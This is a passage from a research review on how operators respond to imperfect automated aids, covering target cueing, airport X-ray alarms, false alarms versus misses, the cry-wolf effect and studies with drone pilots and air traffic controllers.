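| Perfect arrow | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Real detector (right 88.9% of the time) | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

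The detector made participants slightly faster but not reliably more accurate. They followed 88 of its 112 wrong cues (79%), which accounted for nearly all of their mistakes with the detector. The 25 participants made 40 searches each with it and were 90.7% accurate, so they made about 93 mistakes in total.

Participants using the detector avoided most of the errors they would have made alone, but they repeated most of the detector's errors. The detector and an unaided person were each right about nine times out of ten, so the pair should have done better than either if they had made different mistakes and corrected each other's.

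However, participants did not follow the arrow blindly. Their searches took an average of 16.3 seconds when it was wrong and 7.3 seconds when it was right. Raikwar suggests that participants often sensed a problem, looked for the right object as their memory of it faded, and went back to the marked one when they couldn't find it.

Raikwar also reports an accuracy of 88.3% with correct cues and 33.1% with wrong ones. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 82%, not the 90.7%, so it is safer to rely on the count of cues followed. The rate it gives is close to that for the scripted arrow, with which students went wrong 87% of the time. At least for toy blocks, the Wizard of Oz method does not seem to have exaggerated the problem.

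### Radar images with four wrong boxes

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a much older experiment that used a real cueing algorithm and real military imagery. Twelve volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base viewed radar images that an F-15 had recorded over Florida. None had used radar operationally, though nine had been in similar studies.

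Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck resembling it and a communications van, and the volunteers had to click on the launcher. Length was the best way to tell the launcher from the truck, as the launcher was about eleven pixels long and the truck about seven. The volunteers saw 180 images with boxes around the four regions that the algorithm scored highest, and the same 180 images without boxes. They could switch the boxes off. In a third of the images with boxes, none of the four boxes was on a vehicle.

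| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Scattered trees and scrub | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Four, including launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Four, including all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues conclude that when all of the cues are false alarms, operators do worse than with no aid at all. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the unaided figure of 79% covers all 180 images, while the 71% for false alarms covers only the 60 on which the algorithm failed. Vehicles that the algorithm missed may well have been harder for people to find too. The three aided conditions average about 80%, almost the same as with no boxes. These results could occur even if the boxes had changed nobody's answer and the three sets of images differed only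 in difficulty. The volunteers had seen the same 60 images without boxes, so a fair comparison was possible, but See and colleagues do not report it. They also do not report how many of the wrong clicks fell inside a box.

The effect on confidence is more convincing because it comes from the same images with and without boxes. Among scattered trees and scrub, average confidence rose from 3.1 without boxes to 3.8 with them on a six-point scale, while accuracy was 63% without boxes and 62% with them. See and colleagues regard the extra confidence as a benefit, but it seems more like a hazard for someone deciding whether to attack, because the volunteers became surer without being right more often.

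### Rejecting the alarm and missing the knife

Airport screeners use a similar aid, which frames anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive. It may frame a harmless object while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99.

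The screeners had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated aid correctly framed 48 of the bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, for a PPV of 60%. The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong alarms fell. For one group they were all in harmless bags, for another all in bags that held a gun or a knife, and for the third they were split evenly between the two.

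Screeners whose aid produced miscues found fewer knives than those whose aid gave wrong alarms only in harmless bags, by about eight percentage points. The differences were smaller and less consistent for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. Every group found at least 90% of the bombs.

For most of the wrong alarms, the screeners recognised that the framed object was not a bomb. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some stopped searching once they had judged that object, much as people may stop after finding a first target. If so, an operator can judge the marked object correctly and still miss the real target because of the cue.

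In the group with only miscues, 16 of the 32 knives shared a bag with a wrong frame, compared with only 8 in the mixed group. If a wrong frame made knives harder to detect only in its own bag, the mixed group should have missed fewer knives, but it did no better. Huegli and colleagues propose that the group with only miscues learned that a wrong frame always meant a gun or knife somewhere else, while the mixed group could learn no such rule. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

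The experiment had no group without the aid, so it cannot show that screeners would have found more knives on their own. The effect was also much smaller than in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues summarise. Students in that study searched grey X-ray images for knives and missed most of them when the aid marked something else. The screeners' professional training may account for some of the difference, as may the colours in the newer images, which make dangerous items stand out.

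### When do people reject a wrong cue?

The clearest case of people ignoring bad cues comes from the radar experiment. On open ground, the 12 volunteers each saw 20 images in which all four boxes were wrong, and they found the launcher every time. Three bright vehicles stood out against the grass and sand, so it was easy to see that the boxes were in the wrong place. The volunteers did much worse among trees, where the errors were harder to see because trees can also return a strong radar signal.

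An error is also easier to see when the operator knows exactly what the target looks like. Screeners have spent years learning to recognise bombs, which have a detonator, a power source and usually wires, whereas the students in Colorado had only a few seconds with a picture of some toy blocks. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two groups. It also makes the students' results a poor guide to how an operator would do when looking for a familiar type of tank. They may be a better guide to how an operator would do when using a photograph to find a particular white van.

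Similarity between the marked object and the target should matter for the same reason. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) give the example of a screener who might mistake a pen for a knife seen end-on, but would not mistake a pair of socks for one. They tested 120 students with an aid that falsely marked either objects shaped somewhat like a gun or knife or objects that were plainly neither. The paper's abstract contradicts itself about which kind of false alarm did more harm. The difference in plausibility was also small. In a pilot study, people rated the supposedly plausible objects at only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the implausible ones.

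If similarity matters, better detectors may reduce the problem less than their error rates suggest. A poor detector marks rocks and shadows, which an operator can dismiss at a glance. A better detector no longer makes those mistakes, and its remaining errors probably more often involve objects that a person would also mistake for targets.

Checking a cue takes a screener much less work than it took a student in the 2023 experiment, because a screener can reject a frame by looking at one spot in one image, while the student had to search the whole room to reject the arrow properly. When a thorough check would take the operator too long, someone else can sometimes do it. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second inspection, where staff test it for traces of explosives or open it. The screener would still search the image for weapons but would no longer decide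 whether the alarm was right. A military operator may have an equivalent, such as a second sensor or a drone that can fly closer, but often will not.

Screeners also had more reason to check, because two in five alarms were wrong, compared with only one cue in six or one in nine in the Colorado experiments. Warden and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to follow an aid's errors when the aid was more reliable, and one study with the opposite result. The first result is to be expected, because it takes much stronger evidence to overrule a cue that is right 99 times out of 100 than one that is right five times out of six.

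## Do frequent false alarms make operators ignore the aid?

Operators tend to accept the mistakes of an aid that is usually right. But when most of an aid's alerts are false, operators may respond slowly or stop responding, and so miss real targets that the aid has found. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It seems likely in target cueing, since 50 of the 59 alerts in the tile example were false.

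Frequent false alarms can make operators ignore alerts in the laboratory, but the effect depends heavily on whether operators can check an alert and have time to do so. Students who couldn't check left many alerts unanswered once at least half of all alerts were false. Students with a quick way to check usually did so, even when nine alerts in ten were false. Air traffic controllers, who can look at the aircraft tracks, show little sign of the effect.

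### Slow responses and partial responses

Breznitz (1984) named the effect in *Cry Wolf*, a book about how people respond to a threat after earlier warnings of it have proved false. One chapter covers attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms, an idea that later appeared in research on drivers.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties for both. The warnings varied in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct. Responses were fast when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. In between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. According to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard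 and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were still fast at a PPV of 39%, but most were slow at 25%.

Getty and colleagues found that participants' strategies, including their slow responses to warnings, were close to optimal for the payoffs. If participants would lose more by dropping the tracking task for three false warnings than they would gain by answering one true warning quickly, they are right to finish what they are doing first.

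Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people answered alarms. They gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none. The experiment comes from a dissertation by Bliss (1993), *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, which also varied how urgent the alarms were and how hard the students' main task was. Both modestly affected how often students responded.

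### Why matching is usually a poor policy

Take an operator who has nothing to go on but the alarm and its PPV, p, and who answers a share r of the alarms at random. The operator makes the right decision on a share

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

of them. This is a straight line in r, so the best value of r is always at one end. If 75% of alarms are true, answering every alarm gives 75% right decisions. Matching gives 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If 25% are true, ignoring every alarm gives 75% and matching again gives 62.5%.

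That calculation treats a missed target and a needless response as equally bad. If a miss is C times as bad, the operator should answer every alarm when p × C is greater than 1 − p, and otherwise none. For the tile aid, with 9 true alerts and 50 false ones, the operator should answer all of them if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The aid's threshold only made sense if a miss was about sixty times as bad, so an operator with the same priorities and no way to check the alerts should act on every one. An operator who matched their response rate to the share of true alerts would act on about 9 of the 59, and on average one or two of those would be real targets.

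An operator whose response rate matches the share of true alarms may still be using a good strategy. If 25% of alarms were true, an operator who could perfectly tell true alarms from false ones would answer 25% of them. We also need to know whether participants had other evidence, and which alarms they answered, to judge their strategy from the response rate.

### What changes when operators can check

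The experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the most useful here because they varied the chance to check and kept nearly everything else the same. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where a container of the product came up for inspection about every ten seconds. The aid showed a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it did not. Students could then send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic. They earned two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had reworked a good container or passed a faulty one.

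The aid always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Manzey and colleagues varied only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% to about 82%, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw how many hits, misses and false alarms the aid had made, so they knew how far to trust a red light.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Alarms 10% true | Alarms 90% true |
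|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Mostly ignored | Nearly all followed |
| 2 | 80 | 8 s | 1 | Mostly checked | More often followed than checked |
| 3 | 60 | 14 s | 1 | Mostly checked | More often followed than checked |
| 4 | 60 | 8 s | 2 | Mostly ignored | More often followed than checked |

In the first experiment, 35 students had alarms that were true half the time or less. By the second block of trials, 16 of them were ignoring at least 90% of the alarms. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them.

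Most of the 56 students answered either nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. Averaging the two groups together produced what looked like matching, with a response rate that rose with the PPV. The students who answered only some alarms mostly answered more than matching would predict, for instance 20% when a tenth were true and 66% when half were. Schuler points out that a student who followed every alarm at first and ignored every alarm later would also look like a partial responder, so some of these students may not have been choosing between individual alarms.

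The students could not check whether an alarm was true, and the penalty for answering a false alarm was the same as for ignoring a true one. Ignoring the alarms was therefore the best policy when fewer than half were true, and it left more time for ordering chemicals. Students who kept answering some of the alarms lost points by doing so.

The second experiment let students open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Looking at it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. When 10% or 30% of alarms were true, none of the 32 students ignored 90% of them, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. Students whose alarms were 10% true did best, making the right decision on 98% of them. Students whose alarms were 70% true accepted more of them without looking and made the right decision on 82%.

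Manzey and colleagues describe this as "over-checking", and a rough calculation supports them for the worst alarms. With a PPV of 10%, 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which only four were true. Catching those four instead of letting them pass was worth about 16 points. Across the three groups with the lowest PPVs, students completed about 14 fewer chemical orders per block than similar groups had in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. At a PPV of 30%, about 14 alarms were true, and checking was clearly worthwhile.

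Students checked only slightly less in the third experiment, where each check was slowed to about 14 seconds. Adding work had more effect. In the fourth experiment, students also had to open and close valves to change the plant's coolant, and those with a PPV of 10% went back to ignoring most alarms. Checking was still the most common response among those with a PPV of 30%.

The fourth experiment is the closest of the four to a soldier's situation. The tile aid's PPV of 15% falls between the level at which busy students stopped checking alarms and the level at which they kept checking, so it is hard to say whether they would have checked that aid's alarms.

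### Compliance and checking across studies

Schuler combined results from 22 publications from 1996 to 2021 in which participants used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Each slope below gives the change in a response, in percentage points, for a one-point rise in PPV or NPV.

| Response | Compared with | Slope | Data points | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an alert without checking | PPV | 0.74 | 93 | 12 |
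| Checking an alert | PPV | −0.52 | 21 | 3 |
| Accepting a silence without checking | NPV | 0.89 | 82 | 9 |
| Checking a silence | NPV | −0.90 | 20 | 2 |

If the PPV rises from 50% to 60%, people follow about seven more alerts in every hundred without checking and check about five fewer. This is good evidence that compliance falls gradually as false alarms become more common, with no single point at which operators in general stop following alerts. But the slopes describe group averages, and the first plant experiment shows that a smooth average can include some people who follow nearly every alert and others who follow almost none.

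The two lines for alerts cross at a PPV of about 70%, and the two for silences at an NPV of about 60%. Schuler interprets these as the points at which operators switch from checking the aid to following it blindly. That interpretation seems too strong, because the lines come from different sets of experiments. The checking lines are based on only two or three articles, and the analysis treats differences in workload as noise, although workload made a large difference in the plant. The analysis also leaves out response times, so it doesn't cover the kind of slowing that Getty and colleagues found.

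Some operators adjust too little to an aid's quality. In Meyer's 2001 warning-light experiment, participants kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display being judged. A box drawn on a sensor image is also part of the display, so a poor target cue may keep influencing operators who have good reason to ignore it.

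### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic control offers a rare chance to study the cry-wolf effect in experts doing their real work. Controllers' software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts in the United States. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

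Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. With only five centres to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a severe one.

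The result conflicts with the laboratory findings less than it seems to. A false alert rate of 45% means a PPV of 55%, and students who could check alarms of about that quality rarely ignored them either. By the formula given earlier, acting on every alert at that PPV is worthwhile even if a missed conflict is no worse than a needless response. Controllers therefore had no good reason to ignore the alerts, and we can't infer from the study what they would do with an aid that was wrong five times out of six.

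In air traffic control, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. The estimates depend partly on how often controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers were right not to respond to the rest. A broader report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, also found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many alerts were very brief.

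*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes the most extreme case, a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. The whole system gave only one true alert every five or six months, so many controllers may never have seen one. Operators who find alerts useless may also switch them off, and any study of how operators respond to alerts would then miss those operators. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, warns that deactivating these systems removes a layer of protection.

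### Warnings that drivers did not use

In two recent driving experiments, people seemed to disregard even a fairly good warning. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam clips, some with beeps meant to warn of a hazard but not to indicate where it was.

In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. The beeps were sometimes early, late or missing, but there were no false alarms. The beeps made drivers respond faster at every timing, even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Earlier beeps helped more, although the earliest ones lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

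In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half of the clips had no hazard, and the drivers first had to decide whether there was one. Of the 100 beeps, 80 were true for one group and only 50 for the other, so the second group's beeps gave no information about whether a clip had a hazard. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. The data favoured no effect over some effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

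Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers ignore warnings when some of them are false. Drivers in the second group had good reason to ignore the beeps. Surprisingly, the first group gained nothing from beeps with a PPV of 80%, even though students in the chemical plant study readily followed alarms of similar quality.

False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the drivers' task also changed between the experiments. When a hazard was certain, drivers could use a beep as a signal to answer. When it was not, they still had to watch the road to decide, and a beep at the moment the hazard began to develop added little to what they could see. They were already right about 93% of the time. They also didn't ignore the beeps completely, because they were quicker to say that a clip was safe after a false one. The experiment therefore shows that the beeps didn't help, but not that false alarms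 had destroyed the drivers' trust in them.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever the percentage. Some driving-simulator studies with eight or fewer false alarms found that drivers continued to comply, whereas drivers in Song and Wolfe's experiment heard at least 20. The idea is especially relevant to target cueing, where a drone could produce 20 false alarms in minutes. But the experiment didn't vary the number of false alarms separately from the rate.

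A cue that marks a location may be harder to ignore than a beep. In an earlier study from the same group, drivers responded faster with a visual cue showing where the hazard would be, even when the cue was right only half of the time, but their accuracy fell drastically when it was wrong. This result is much more like the experiments in which students followed arrows to the wrong toy blocks, and it suggests that false alarms from a target cueing aid may keep misleading operators after they would have started ignoring a beep.

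### Why controllers and students might differ

Controllers, like the students in the second plant experiment, have the raw data, so they can quickly compare an alert with the tracks on the screen. When a conflict was hard to visualise, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers depended more on the aid to warn them but complied less with its alerts. This fits the idea that compliance falls when an alert is hard to check. An operator with a drone's video on the screen is in a fairly good position to check an alert, while one who receives only an icon on a map is closer to the students who couldn't check at all.

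Controllers are also experts who often see a conflict coming before the software alerts them. That makes false alerts less harmful, but it also means controllers may not have needed many of the true ones. Someone searching unfamiliar terrain for a camouflaged vehicle usually lacks this advance knowledge. None of these studies compared experts and novices using the same alerts, so it isn't clear how much expertise matters apart from the access to data that comes with the job.

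The consequences of a miss also differ greatly. A student lost two points, whereas a controller who ignores a true alert might contribute to a collision. People seem to give misses extra weight even when both errors carry the same penalty, as they did in the plant experiments. Students there checked alarms that were 90% likely to be false but often accepted alarms that were 90% likely to be true. Where misses have very serious consequences and operators can't check the alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with cockpit collision warnings.

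Some false alarms make sense to the person who gets them. If two aircraft are converging and one turns away in time, the alert may count as false, but the controller can see what caused it. Song and Wolfe describe driving studies in which Lees and Lee (2007) and others call such alarms "unnecessary" rather than false. Drivers' compliance and ratings were both higher for systems that gave unnecessary alarms than for systems whose alarms had no visible cause.

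The same could apply to target cueing, since an operator can easily understand why software marked a parked tractor but not why it marked a patch of sand. Operators may therefore keep heeding a detector for longer if its false alarms are mostly tractors, although those errors are also harder to catch.

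## Are false alarms worse than misses?

Designers can usually reduce an aid's misses only by accepting more false alarms, so they need to know which kind of error harms operators more. In the best-known comparison, students did worse with an aid that gave false alarms than with an equally reliable aid that missed faults. But other experiments have had different results, and in one of them pilots did much better with the aid that was more prone to false alarms. False alarms probably do more damage when they make up a large share of alerts, as they usually do when targets are rare. Hardly any experiments have tested misses under those conditions.

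### What each error should do

Most of this research tests the independence model, which grew out of Meyer's distinction between compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting that no alert means no target). According to the model, misses reduce only reliance, and false alarms reduce only compliance, because a false alarm gives operators a reason to doubt the next alert but not the absence of one.

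To see what this predicts, take an operator who watches a gauge with an aid's help while flying a drone. In a session of T seconds, the aid gives n alerts. The operator checks a share s of them, at c seconds each, and also spends a share m of the session looking at the gauge while the aid is silent. The time lost from flying is then

n × s × c + m × T.

Misses should raise m, because the operator has to look for failures the aid has not flagged. Flying gets worse throughout the session, but the operator still responds quickly to alerts. False alarms should not change m. They raise n and lower s, so flying could get better or worse, while responses to real failures become slower and less frequent.

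| The aid's errors | While the aid is silent | After an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | Attention stays on the other task | Slow or missing responses |
| Mostly misses | Attention returns to the raw data | Fast responses |

So an aid prone to false alarms can harm performance on the other task just by interrupting the operator, which wouldn't contradict the model. A proper test has to measure performance on the other task while the aid is silent.

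### Student pilots and a drone's gauges

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. The participants flew several legs, searched for ground targets and watched gauges for system failures, which an aid announced with a sound. With the less reliable aids, participants' detection of failures was poorer when the aid gave false alarms, and their performance on the other tasks was poorer when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

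In Dixon and colleagues' account of the same results, false alarms seemed to affect reliance as well as compliance, but the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to confirm or rule this out.

Eye tracking is a more direct measure. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used it with 39 student pilots on similar missions. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One group's aid made three false alarms and one miss, another group's made three misses and one false alarm, and a third group's was perfect. A fourth group had no aid. "Busy" in the table means the pilot was inspecting a target when the failure occurred.

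| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Share of time looking at the camera view | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Ground targets found, not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay between alert and first look, busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

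Most of these results fit the model. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more and at the camera view less, but when an alert came they looked as promptly as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to look, then spent roughly seven more seconds making sure the failure was real before responding.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, which the model doesn't predict. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the false alarms made pilots generally distrust the aid. However, this aid also missed one failure, so a little extra watching was reasonable, and some of the looks may have followed false alarms.

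Which aid was worse depends on which task matters more. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 16 percentage points fewer failures than those with the miss-prone aid, but users of the false-alarm-prone aid found 14 points more ground targets. The groups had only about ten pilots each, and the differences in targets found were marginally significant.

In these simulations, the aid monitored the drone's own systems. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) came closer to target cueing because its aid searched for military targets alongside the operator. The study also varied which task operators were told to prioritise. Even an aid with 60% reliability helped, but when operators prioritised the task with the false-alarm-prone aid, the combined performance of person and aid got worse. In a 2005 report by the same three researchers, as summarised by Dixon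 and colleagues, false alarms disrupted the other task at least as much as misses did.

### Two aids, each wrong on 32 trials out of 80

Each drone pilot experienced only a handful of errors, so Dixon and colleagues gave students far more of them in the gauge experiment described earlier. The 32 students worked in four groups of eight, with no aid, a perfect aid, an aid that made only false alarms, or an aid that made only misses. The researchers dropped one student in the last group for unusually bad tracking.

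Each trial lasted 30 seconds and began with a new permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The students read the thousands from a bar and the hundreds from a moving needle, and pressed a key if the total went out of range. Any failure or false alarm came between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The students knew which kind of error their aid tended to make, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they were right.

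| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alert | Tracking error before any failure or alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – | 131 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 98 |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 182 |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 243 |

The text of the 2006 report gives the tracking error as 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, yet describes the perfect aid as probably helping. A higher error means worse tracking, and the table gives the two figures the other way round, so they are almost certainly swapped in the text. This hardly affects the main comparison, because both figures are well below those for the poor aids.

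The effects of misses matched the model's predictions. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked worse than students with the perfect aid while the aid was silent, but they responded to alerts just as fast. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts, as the model predicts, but tracking error during silence was also about two and a half times as high as with the perfect aid. The model predicts no difference there, because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure. The false-alarm-prone group also tracked worse than the miss-prone group, though that difference was not statistically significant.

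The d′ figures don't separate misses from false alarms, but we can calculate both from how often the students agreed with the aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid missed about 3 of the 40 failures and reported about 12 that had not happened. With the miss-prone aid, they missed fewer than 2 and falsely reported about 7. The false-alarm-prone aid therefore led to more errors of both kinds, so it was worse however the two are weighted.

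However, most of the additional mistakes were false reports. Students accepted 35% of the aid's false alarms but still agreed with 93% of its true alerts. If the same happened with a target cueing aid, its false alarms would mainly lead operators to report things that are not targets, and only occasionally to miss real ones.

The students with the miss-prone aid had at least 18 seconds to notice a failure on the gauge that the aid had missed, and they caught 95% of these failures. An operator searching terrain may have much less time to catch what the aid misses, such as a vehicle that passes through a drone's camera view in three seconds.

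The tracking result can also be explained without rejecting the independence model. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the same seven-second window. A student who expected an alert nine times out of ten would sensibly prepare by working out the new range and looking at the needle beforehand. Tracking would suffer during this preparation, even if the student trusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students responded slowly when the alert came, but the students might have been slower still without preparing.

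A separate analysis of silent trials with no failure gave the same result, but each student in the false-alarm-prone group had only eight such trials. Students couldn't know at the start that a trial would be silent, so they would have prepared on these trials too.

### A gunner with a robot to run

Chen and Terrence made the comparison in a simulated tank and got a more complicated answer. Twenty-four students from the University of Central Florida did much the same tasks as in the 2007 experiment: gunnery, searching for targets through a robot's camera, and answering spoken questions. A simulated AiTR system indicated the direction of hostile targets with vibrations around the waist and a red dot on a diagram of the vehicle.

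For half of the students, the aid marked all ten hostile targets in each scenario and gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it marked two of the ten and gave no false alarms. Both aids were 60% reliable. The students also had to report ten neutral targets, which neither aid marked.

| Averages over three kinds of robot task | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets found | 66% | 55% |
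| Neutral targets found | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets found | 77% | 76% |
| Questions answered correctly | 78% | 83% |

Neither aid was clearly better overall, but Chen and Terrence found that the better aid depended on a student's attentional control. Before the experiment, the students rated their own attentional control in a questionnaire, including how easily they switch between tasks. Those with high ratings found more hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, while those with low ratings found more with the false-alarm-prone aid. The robot task showed the same pattern.

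Chen and Terrence think students with low ratings found it hard to do all the tasks at once, so they relied on whichever aid they had. That worked well when the aid marked every hostile target and badly when it missed eight out of ten. Students with high ratings trusted their own ability to multitask. They searched for themselves when the aid was prone to misses, but they ignored many true alerts when it was prone to false alarms.

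If this is right, earlier experiments could conflict partly because their participants differed. But the evidence is thin, because the analysis also divided students by spatial ability, leaving eight groups of about three people. Chen and Terrence report a similar reversal for neutral targets as statistically significant, but the F value they give, 3.6 with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom, is too small to be significant at the usual 5% level.

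The scoring also favoured the false-alarm-prone aid. Chen and Terrence counted the targets that students found, but not shots at non-hostile objects. A student who followed every alert could therefore find every hostile target and lose only time to the eight false alarms.

### Houses marked as tanks

In most of these experiments, alerts signaled that something was wrong but did not mark an object in a scene. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested for the Army's night vision laboratory the kind of marks that target cueing uses. Their 140 participants, 83 undergraduates and 57 people recruited online, clicked on tanks in computer-generated pictures of grassland. A tank icon floated above each object that the aid had identified as a tank. The aid's errors were false alarms (icons above houses) for one group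 and misses (tanks without icons) for the other. Participants had no time limit and worked with six versions of their aid, from 25% to 100% reliable.

Participants whose aid marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a fairly small number of marked houses made participants miss more tanks than they had with no icons, but unmarked tanks never did, however many there were.

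Surprisingly, false marks caused misses here even though the aid that marked houses also marked every tank, so anyone who clicked on every icon would have missed none. Monfort and colleagues found that as false marks increased, participants became less likely to accept true marks and more likely to accept false ones. A pure cry-wolf effect would have made them less likely to accept either kind. Participants also spent less time on each picture. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter overwhelmed some of them, who gave up searching carefully.

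The makeup of the pictures may explain part of this. Each version of the aid came with 36 objects, either tanks or wrongly marked houses. In the false-mark group, houses replaced tanks as the aid got worse, so only 9 tanks were left at 25% reliability. The other group always had 36 tanks. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and they need less time for a picture with fewer tanks to click on. The drop in tanks can't explain much of the harm from a few false marks, because the false-mark group still had 30 tanks at 85% reliability.

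Monfort and colleagues also calculate "reliability" without counting correct rejections, such as the houses and trees that the aid correctly did not flag. By their count, the tile aid from the first section would be about 15% reliable instead of 95%, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from the gauge experiments.

Distance made the effect of false marks worse. Participants missed more of the distant tanks, especially when the picture also contained marked houses, and they more often accepted a false mark on a distant object. This fits the earlier evidence that people catch an aid's mistakes when they can see them clearly. Monfort and colleagues suggest that designers might have the aid mark only nearby targets and let soldiers concentrate on the distance. That would avoid the least reliable marks, but distant targets would never have a cue, and operators may overlook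 them.

Participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the two kinds of aid about equally trustworthy at each level of reliability, and they found the missing marks more draining, probably because they worked harder to make up for them. An operator who can adjust the aid's threshold might therefore choose a setting that feels easier but leads to worse performance. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far soldiers can turn up a detector's sensitivity, or training them in the risks of doing so.

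### Pilots who did better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found nearly the reverse. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Twelve had an alert with as many misses as false alarms, and another twelve had one with four false alarms for every miss.

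Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert were far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They responded about a second more slowly, but only in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped by giving each conflict time to develop, but they say they can't fully explain such a large improvement. Chance differences between two groups of twelve may have contributed.

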